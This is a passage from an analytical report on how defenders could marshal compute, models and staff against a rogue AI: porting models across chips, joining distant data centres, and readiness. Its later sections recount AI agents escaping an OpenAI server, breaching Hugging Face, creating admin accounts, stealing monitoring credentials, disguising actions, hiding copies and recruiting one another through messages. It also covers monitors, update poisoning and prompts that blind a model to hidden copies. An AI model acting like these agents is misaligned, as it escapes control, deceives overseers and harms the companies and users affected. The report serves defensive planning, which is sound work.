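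A chip's rated peak speed is a poor guide to how well the new version will run on it. Tang and colleagues also trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each make. One make had at least 1.5 times the A100's rated speed but only 32 gigabytes of memory. It processed 31% less text per chip than another make that was rated slower than the A100 but had 64 gigabytes.

### One model on three chip families

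Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, so a well-prepared laboratory can use several kinds of chips at a very large scale. But Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* calls Anthropic's use of two clouds and two families of custom chips extraordinarily rare, since most laboratories rely overwhelmingly on one cloud company and one chip supplier.

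Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how hard it is to keep quality equal across the three chip families. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The first mistakenly sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At its worst, it affected 16% of requests to one model on Anthropic's own service, but less than 0.2% on Amazon's cloud and almost none on Google's.

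The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Engineers identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September, eight days later.

The third fault came from the TPU compiler. Claude writes by calculating the probability of every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August when it rewrote the code. This exposed a deeper error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results depending on factors such as how many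 requests the chips handled together and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's usual tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A defenders' model with similar faults could miss some software flaws without producing any visibly strange output. If Anthropic took more than a week to find faults on chips it knew well, a team that adapted a model in two days could easily overlook similar ones.

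### Kernels written by AI

AI systems may shorten the rewriting. In early 2025, the best language models matched the speed of standard code on fewer than a fifth of the 250 kernel-writing tasks in a test called KernelBench. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important Gemini training kernel 23% faster, and that such work now took days instead of weeks. In December 2025, Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system could write kernels for Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own chips in hours and had solved all 250 KernelBench tasks.

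These are the companies' own results, and porting a whole model involves more than rewriting kernels. Automatic tests can also be wrong. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced very large speedups in February 2025, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program. If AI can rewrite kernels in hours, testing is likely to become the slowest part of a port.

### Three degrees of pooling

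How much compatibility defenders need depends on how closely the chips have to work together.

AI copies that work independently, such as those searching for software flaws, need the least compatibility between chips and software, and they do not have to be copies of the same model. Google could run Gemini on its TPUs while OpenAI ran its own models on Nvidia chips, and neither company would have to port anything. The defenders would need to know how often each model misses a flaw so that they could assign the most important programs to the better model or to both.

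Defenders can use independent clusters more efficiently if they all take work from a shared queue. Suppose they have 10,000 programs to check, and one cluster checks 300 an hour while another checks 100. If each gets half the programs, the slower cluster needs 50 hours. If each instead takes a new program from the queue whenever it finishes one, both finish after 25 hours, and nobody has to measure their speeds in advance.

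A queue shared by several companies needs a common format for requests and results, and an identity system that every company trusts to establish who may send work and who may see the results. If a cluster takes a program but returns nothing within, say, an hour, the queue should give the program to another cluster. Engineers could build this much faster than they could port a model to new chips, but the queue would be an obvious target. A rogue AI that broke into it could steal the list of unrepaired flaws or mark unchecked programs as safe.

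The hardest case is a single job that runs across different makes of chip, such as training one large model. The chips must constantly exchange data, but Nvidia's and AMD's communication libraries work only with their own company's chips. Older libraries can connect the two by copying everything through the servers' ordinary memory, which is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead sent data directly between the chips and achieved 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of one of the older libraries. Each training step became only 9% to 17% faster, because calculation took up most of each step for the small models tested.

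In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server of eight Nvidia chips to a server of eight AMD chips and trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran some of each model's layers on the AMD chips and the rest on the Nvidia chips. The mixed system ran at 98% of the speed of Nvidia chips alone for one model and 94% for the other, apparently measured per chip. It was about 0.5% and 2% slower, respectively, than the average of the two single-vendor systems. But training often froze during development, and the team had to debug it extensively to make it stable.

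At a larger scale, Tang and colleagues trained their 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four makes. The combined cluster processed 104% as much text as the four separate clusters together, because the software gave the parts of the model that needed the most memory to the chips that had it. In that test, the combined cluster processed four times as much data per training step as each separate cluster. When it processed the same amount per step as each separate cluster, the figure fell to 77%. The 77% figure overstates the efficiency lost by mixing chips, because each chip had a quarter as much work per step, which would make almost any cluster less efficient.

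In another of Tang and colleagues' tests, on 1,408 chips of two makes, each training step took 26% longer when engineers divided the model evenly than when they matched the division to the chips. Amazon had about 700,000 chips at its New Carlisle site by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, roughly 500 times as many as in this test. The experiments therefore do not establish that a frontier training run on mixed chips would work.

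A laboratory can also use two chip families for one model without combining them in a single job, for example by training the model on one and running it on the other. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists Amazon's Nova Pro as trained on both Trainium and Nvidia chips, though the two may not have been used at the same time.

### A small cost or separate pools

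The experiments and Anthropic's operations support the view that differences between chips only slightly reduce how much work the total stock of compute can do. For example, if 65 of 100 units of compute are Nvidia chips and a ported model is 20% less efficient on the other 35, the whole stock would do as much work as 93 units of Nvidia chips.

But those results came after the engineers had done the porting. If a crisis began tomorrow and the defenders' model ran only on Nvidia chips, they couldn't use the other 35 units during the first days. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia chips remain the default in published AI research, so a specialized model from a university or a government agency would probably have this problem.

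The split matters less if defenders can use the models that already run on each owner's chips. Gemini runs on Google's TPUs, Claude on Amazon's Trainium, and various models on Nvidia chips, so f(t) for a search through public code could be 0.9 or higher outside China. It would be much lower for work that depends on one particular model, such as studying the rogue AI. Defenders with a copy of the rogue AI's weights would need chips that can run it correctly, and porting it to other chips might change the behavior they wanted to study.

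Porting a few defensive models in advance would be worthwhile, but engineers would have to keep testing the ported versions. Anthropic says that any change to its infrastructure requires careful checks on every platform. A compiler update might break a port that used to work.

### Variety as protection against a single flaw

Anthropic also says that using several chip families makes its service more resilient. The TPU faults support this, since neither affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's clouds. Using several families could also help against attacks. If a rogue AI found a way to take over any server running Nvidia's software, defenders who could use only Nvidia chips might lose all their compute, while those who could also use TPUs and Trainium would keep about a third of theirs.

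However, variety also gives the rogue AI more software to attack. Suppose each chip family has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, independently of the others. Using three families instead of one cuts the chance that all the chips are vulnerable from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least some are vulnerable from 10% to 27%. Variety helps defenders if they can stop a break-in on one family from spreading to the others, so the clusters should not share passwords or administrators' accounts.

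The families are also less independent than this calculation assumes. They often use the same operating system, and the software by Wang and colleagues relies on different makes of accelerator sharing the same type of network between servers. If every cluster also runs the same model, a prompt that tricks it into ignoring a hidden copy of the rogue AI could work on all of them. Protecting against that would require different models as well as different chips.

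## Joining distant data centers into one computation

Defenders would rarely need to join distant data centers into one computation, since copies of a model can search for software flaws independently. Joining sites matters mainly for training one large model faster than a single site can.

Colossus 1, running at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed, would take about six and a half days to do a training run of 10^26 calculations, or 13 days if the training needed 16-bit arithmetic. Four such sites, joined with no loss of speed, would finish in a quarter of that time. Finishing sooner could mean having a new model while the rogue AI can still be stopped.

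Most defensive training would be much smaller. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. Defenders with sole use of one such site could train most of what they needed there. They would have more reason to join sites if each owner released only part of a cluster.

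### What the sites have to exchange

The usual way to share training between sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. In each step, each site processes a different batch of text and computes an adjustment to every weight. The sites average these adjustments, called gradients, and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. In synchronous training, no site starts the next step until the slowest has finished and the gradients have arrived.

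A gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per number, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second, and 1.6 seconds over a link that carries ten. Distance adds little, because light in fiber travels 4,000 kilometers in about 20 milliseconds.

Suppose each step takes five seconds of calculation, and the chips wait during the exchange. They would calculate 24% of the time on the slower link (5 of every 21 seconds) and 76% on the faster one. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, average traffic would fall a hundredfold. Even on the slower link, the chips would then calculate for 500 seconds and wait for 16, which means calculating 97% of the time.

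The delay matters much more if engineers split the model itself between sites. If data had to cross the 4,000-kilometer link at each layer of a 100-layer model, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, the crossings alone would add four seconds to each step. Engineers therefore try to keep this kind of splitting inside one site. Delay can also slow data-parallel training when steps are short or the sites exchange many small messages. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates data-parallel training at two sites and puts the best distance between them at 10 to 100 kilometers.

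### Training apart and exchanging rarely

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. The sites then average how much their weights have changed from the shared starting weights, and use that average to make one outer update to the shared model. Every site continues from the updated model.

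For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and training moves it to 1.10 at one site and 1.20 at another. The average change is 0.15. With an outer step size of 0.7, a common setting, the shared weight moves to 1.105. The method then adds momentum, which moves the weight somewhat further in the direction of earlier updates. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight workers matched synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

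The copies diverge between exchanges, so some of each site's training progress is lost in the averaging. This loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies they would need six times as much compute as one cluster. If that holds, a rogue AI that trained on thousands of scattered stolen machines would lose a much larger share of its compute than defenders who joined a few large clusters.

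The original method also had to wait for its slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this waiting. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and the sites exchange one at each step while training continues, so the link carries a small, steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. A central program on ordinary processors combines the fragments. It can proceed when only one site has reported, though it waits briefly for others if there is time, and it gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

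If a site fails, the others keep training. When it returns, it copies the current model from a healthy site. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, with one failing about every 26 seconds, training split across eight separate groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. This tolerance would be useful to defenders if a rogue AI attacked the sites or if owners took back their machines.

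The method also works well when chips arrive in batches. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, temporarily doubling the compute cut training time by a quarter, the best possible result for that schedule. The estimated time for conventional training did not improve, because that training has to stop while new machines receive the model.

Compression reduces the traffic further. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%. However, a training run called Covenant-72B used 2 bits successfully. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and saved the unsent remainder to add to later updates (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Saving the remainder probably helped the run tolerate such coarse numbers.

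The table applies these methods to the trillion-parameter model. The slowest link is the one between Microsoft's West Europe and Norway East cloud regions, which *GeoMesh* (2026) reports at 940 megabits a second.

| What each site sends | Size | At 1 terabit/s | At 10 gigabits/s | At 940 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 71 minutes |
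| Covenant-72B's compression | 27 GB | 0.2 seconds | 22 seconds | 4 minutes |

With the strongest compression and an exchange every 100 steps, two sites could keep their chips busy about two thirds of the time even on the slowest link. But nobody seems to have published a test of compression this strong on a trillion-parameter model.

### How good the resulting models are

The experiments disagree about how much quality the sites lose by exchanging rarely.

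| Experiment | Parameters | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality test | 9 billion | 8 groups of chips | Text score 68.0, against 67.8 for conventional training; image score 55.3, against 56.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with at least 8 Nvidia B200s | 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B |
| Three public supercomputers | 0.6 billion | Sites in the Netherlands, Finland and the US | Perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one site |

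Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The supercomputer experiment in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) had by far the worst result, perhaps partly because it trained on only about 4 billion tokens. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method was slightly behind conventional training after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. They also had more opportunity to tune it. Palanciyan and colleagues kept the settings the same for a fair comparison, but a higher learning rate would have improved the single-site model's perplexity to 24.5 and widened the gap.

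The Covenant-72B comparison is less controlled. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much text, but the two models also differed in their data and training recipes, and LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests. The result still shows that a model of this size can be trained well over ordinary internet connections.

Covenant-72B was still small by the standards of the large laboratories. Its training took about 5 × 10^23 calculations, which is roughly what Colossus 1 does in 45 minutes at 30% of its rated speed. An earlier volunteer run, INTELLECT-1 by the startup Prime Intellect, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s. The participants worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 7 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a centralized one trained with similar compute.

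At the end of 2025, the largest active volunteer network that Epoch AI found trained at about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data center. Epoch AI thinks frontier training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Hyperscalers already have the compute, so this limit would not apply to them.

### Links that one owner has planned

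Large companies have already trained single models across several of their own data centers. Google trained *Gemini 2.5* (2025) synchronously on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers, as it had with an earlier Gemini model in 2023. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run did useful work 93% of the time. But Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says the data centers were near one another, so the run is weak evidence about sites thousands of kilometers apart. The same article mentions an Nvidia test that trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

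A dedicated network connects Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta and lets the company move different kinds of AI work between them, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft does not seem to have published how well a single training run performs across the two sites.

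Epoch AI has also designed, on paper, a much larger system that would join 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber and use 10 gigawatts of power to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each training step would take about five seconds, and each exchange less than a quarter of a second. Those exchanges would require 6 million gigabits a second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

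A company could not build new links between distant data centers during a crisis, because it would have to get permits in many places and bury the cable. Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a joined system has more parts that can fail. Defenders could use any links the owner had already built, and could start about as fast as the owner could reassign its clusters.

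### Links improvised between rivals

If OpenAI and Google needed to join their clusters in an emergency, they would have to use whatever connections existed. Software that works inside one cluster might not work between them. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that RoCEv2, a common way for chips in a cluster to read one another's memory, does not naturally extend to long-distance networks. The connections could also be unreliable. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) measured delays between Amazon's cloud and several universities and found that they varied greatly over time and from site to site. This variation leaves the fastest machines waiting for the slowest.

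Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States, without reserving extra bandwidth. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center, while conventional training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve bandwidth in advance. Rivals joining their data centers in a crisis probably would not have done so, which makes the comparison more relevant to defense. But Google owned all the machines and ran the same software on them.

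The three supercomputers are a closer match in organization, though not in scale. They belong to separate institutions, use different makes of chip, and share no file system, and every job waits in a local queue. One of the connections allowed only short web requests, so the team adapted its software to use them. Sites left the run four times in almost 24 hours. The system reassigned the 1.2% of data blocks they had been holding, without losing or repeating any.

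However, a run on two of the supercomputers took almost 20 hours, compared with less than six on the faster one alone. Each exchange between the sites added about 110 seconds, which was 32% of the total time when exchanges happened every 100 steps and 6% when they happened every 1,000. In one test, the faster site spent 75% of each round waiting for the slower one, until the team gave the faster site more work. Defenders should therefore check whether their best site would finish sooner alone.

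When sites become free at different times, Palanciyan and colleagues project that starting a run on whichever sites are available, rather than waiting for all of them, would shorten it by 18% to 43%. Their projection assumes idealized queues. Their team also already had accounts and willing partners at each site, whereas rival companies would first have to agree on access.

The companies would also have to trust one another with the model, since every site would hold a complete copy. They might use an openly published model instead, if one were good enough.

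A rogue AI that controlled one site could corrupt the shared model through that site's updates. Covenant-72B accepted updates from strangers, so a program tested some of them on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model, and limited the influence of unusually large ones. These checks should catch crude sabotage, but they might miss an update that improved the model in general while teaching it to overlook one type of hidden copy. Defenders would be safer admitting only sites they had already checked.

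Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would suit improvised links better. Only the step that adjusts the weights needs a tightly connected cluster. Other sites can run a slightly outdated copy of the model to attempt tasks, and send back text instead of gradients. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 machines. The machines attempting tasks used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights.

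Defenders could divide the work the same way. One trusted cluster would train the model, while other companies' sites ran it to repair programs with known flaws. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, those sites could supply 80% of the compute. They would still need copies of the weights, but a compromised site could not directly alter the trusted cluster's model, and that cluster could rerun a sample of the repairs to catch false results.

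## Whether models, tools and staff are ready to use the compute

Once chips are free and can run the software, defenders also need a model they trust, tools that turn its output into action, access to the systems they want to defend, and people who can direct the work and check the results. Readiness means having all four, and it determines q(t), the share of usable compute that does defensive work (set at 0.2 in the toy mobilization).

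Many chips can sit idle if defenders lack the models, tools, staff or data to use them. For example, a team with an excellent model cannot search for stolen accounts unless someone gives it the login records. In 2020, the COVID-19 Consortium similarly had more machines than projects to run on them.

### Why finding more flaws may not fix more

Suppose defenders can find 100 software flaws a day. People can check 60 of them, engineers can write and test 40 repairs, and the software's users can install 20. The table gives each stage's daily capacity, first as it is, then with ten times the compute for finding flaws, then with ten times the capacity at every stage that models can do.

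| Stage | Today | More compute for finding | More compute for finding, checking and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| Repair | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Install | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Users install 20 repairs a day in all three cases. When more compute goes to finding flaws, the number of known but unrepaired flaws grows by 980 a day instead of 80.

The extra searching could still help if defenders knew which flaws mattered most. If 2% of flaws are critical, finding 1,000 flaws a day instead of 100 would uncover 20 critical ones instead of two. A model that ranked the flaws perfectly would let defenders devote all 20 repairs to critical flaws. But if people checked 60 flaws a day at random, they would expect to find only about one critical flaw, however many the models had found.

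How fast users can install repairs depends on who controls the software. A cloud company can update its own servers, and a browser maker can send an update to millions of people. A hospital or factory may have to test the update and wait until it can switch its equipment off. In the meantime, it could disconnect the vulnerable machines if it can manage without them.

### Programs that give defenders strong models

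Anthropic ran into this bottleneck in 2026. In April, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious software flaws. By 22 May, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that progress had previously been limited by how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

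By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 97 confirmed repairs, or about 6% of the reported flaws and less than 1% of all those found. The second figure probably understates the repairs, because the count may omit flaws that partners fixed in their own products. The program was less than two months old, so some maintainers may have had only days to respond.

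Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, is more skeptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. If many of the flaws turn out to be minor, the backlog is less alarming, but the search has also been less useful.

Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

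Models can do some of the repair work too. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That repair rate is far higher than Glasswing's, but no maintainer had to accept the repairs and no user had to install them. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, so defenders could adapt them without joining an access program.

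OpenAI (2026) invites security teams to apply for its trusted access program, which lets individually approved users do security work that its models would otherwise refuse. In September 2026, the company also planned to widen access through a program called Daybreak. A defender who applies only after an attack has started may not be approved in time to use the models against it.

### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

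OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and these helped it detect the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They did not do so immediately. Several security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

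Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work.

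The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials and attack data inside the company.

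Compute does not seem to have been a constraint. If the model read 10,000 tokens for each of 17,000 events, it would need 3.4 × 10^19 calculations, at the earlier rough figure of 200 billion per token. A single server with eight H100s could do that in about six hours at a tenth of its rated speed. Ten such servers could repeat the analysis ten times in the same period.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model before an incident and have it ready to run on their own machines. SANS, a security training organization, similarly advises, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

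### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

The two companies investigated separately for several days before realizing they were dealing with the same agents. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in July 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal server, shuts it down and replaces it |
| 8 | Agents use the replacement to reach the internet |
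| 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face stops them |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation the agents were working on |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
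| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Neither company needed much compute to identify the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account. If the companies had routinely exchanged this kind of evidence, they might have made the connection on 17 July.

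OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 19 July, five and a half hours after the first alert. Early on 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The wider response involved teams from across the company, outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face also hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

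Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had records of its own clusters and full authority over them. A rogue AI hiding copies of itself in other companies' data centers would be much harder to remove completely.

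OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system, in which models read other models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring needs a lot of compute, but staff must also act on the alerts. OpenAI is therefore defining which warnings require escalation and who may stop a job, isolate a system or allow work to resume. It is also building tools that could shut down an evaluation automatically if on-call staff do not respond.

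### How many people the compute needs

After the attack, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for three people to read in that time, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis.

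The safeguards against misuse blocked some of this work too, until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Limited compute seems to have held them back in at least one way, since OpenAI told them it could not recover the exact time of every action within its "time and compute constraints".

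The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 1,400 H100e for six days, so each investigator directed the equivalent of about 460 H100e. At that ratio, defenders would need about 430 investigators to use the 200,000 H100e in the toy mobilization. They would probably need more, because the price of using a model covers more than chip rental.

Three people were also too few to check the results. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to take it on trust. One model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. In a crisis, errors like these might lead defenders to disconnect a healthy system or overlook a hidden copy of the rogue AI.

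AI companies can reassign some of the people they need. Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. If all of them investigated rogue agents at the same ratio of people to chips, they could direct about 70,000 H100e. Defenders would need far fewer people per chip for routine monitoring, where a model raises only occasional alerts, and more for repairs that could break important software.

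### Preparing governments for a rogue AI

In the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, players had to respond to an attack before they knew who was behind it. Each of the four runs lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chose for their careers and knowledge. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack of unknown origin hit the United States. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers for unknown reasons.

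The players disagreed widely about how to respond, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and some of their preferred responses were incompatible. For example, a government that blamed China might prepare to retaliate, while one that blamed a rogue AI might want China's help in removing it. This uncertainty would also affect compute, because defenders don't know whose clusters to avoid until they know which laboratory's model has escaped, and cloud companies may be reluctant to interrupt customers for what could be an ordinary criminal attack.

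Besides the response plan and threat analysis, the players prioritized more resilient critical infrastructure, with secure communications and backups. They noted that most AI experts work for private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Many thought the United States could not respond well with its current capabilities.

More compute was not among the players' priorities. This is only weak evidence that compute would be plentiful, because officials discussing strategy for two hours might not discover a shortage of chips. Some players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread very widely. They might have been more hopeful if they had caught the agents earlier.

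An earlier RAND study of preparedness for loss of control found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Governments and companies also had not agreed on which warning signs mattered most. Tests before release might miss the danger because a model can behave differently when it is being tested. The study recommended that developers set up escalation procedures and practice them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report AI incidents.

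OpenAI's plan to define escalation triggers and assign decision rights would address part of this problem, but only within OpenAI. Outside defenders would still need to know whom to call at each laboratory and cloud company, what evidence would persuade those companies to act, and who could approve access on a weekend. Officials could settle these questions without owning any accelerators.

### Whether defenders can trust their models

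A defensive model may have the same faults as the rogue AI, especially if it comes from the same developer. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents involved in the July attack, and investigators then used it to analyze the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description to Hugging Face's private code. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

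The investigators found no specific case in which Sol lied to them but could not rule it out. They worried that reading about agents that had worked together to break the rules might make Sol more likely to do the same. This is plausible, because many of the agents joined the attack only after reading messages from others. A rogue AI could deliberately leave messages for defensive models to find.

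The records may also be false. In at least 7% of those the investigators examined, agents had disguised actions as something else. All the successful cases they found were small and easy to spot, but a more capable rogue AI might falsify its records more convincingly.

Defenders can reduce these risks by giving the same evidence to models from different developers. Two models that each miss 10% of hidden copies would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they always missed the same copies. Many developers train their models on similar data, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Defenders could test this with records in which they had hidden known copies.

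The choice of model can also raise political problems. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to study its own records, but US officials might not trust a Chinese model to defend a power grid. Running it on isolated machines would stop it from sending data out, but it could still deliberately overlook an attack. Vermeer's concern that a powerful defensive AI might itself escape applies to a model from any country, so defenders should give it only the access its task requires.

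### Whether defenders can trust a cluster

The clusters closest to the rogue AI may be the least safe to use. OpenAI replaced the compromised server on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but within two days agents used the replacement to reach the internet. On 19 July, while staff were investigating a new alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to disable the tool or hide from it, so defenders could not treat a lack of alerts as proof that a cluster was clean.

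After that incident, OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage. A laboratory that had to do the same on a larger scale could resume work sooner if it kept clean copies of its software and models offline and had a small cluster that had never shared passwords or administrators with its other clusters. Defenders could then repeat a sample of the larger clusters' work on the small one and compare the results.

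Outside defenders who take over a cluster have less information about it. They may not know which machines have communicated with the rogue AI or which administrators' accounts it has stolen. They could start by using the cluster to search public code for flaws, which would reveal little to the rogue AI if the cluster were compromised, and check the results on another cluster. They should keep lists of unpatched flaws and access to live networks off the cluster until they have inspected its machines.

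### Whether readiness is a tighter limit than compute

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that a lack of ready models, tools and staff would limit defenders before a lack of chips did. Hugging Face had the machines it needed, but the models it first tried refused to help. Anthropic and its partners found flaws faster than maintainers confirmed repairs. OpenAI had one of the world's largest computing fleets, but its staff let the evaluation continue after the first alert in June.

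However, the attack on Hugging Face was small compared with a rogue AI spreading around the world. If 10,000 companies each needed an eight-GPU server at the same time to investigate an attack, they would need 80,000 GPUs in total, and many of them own none. Continuous monitoring would require more. Chips might then be scarce even though each investigation needed only a few.

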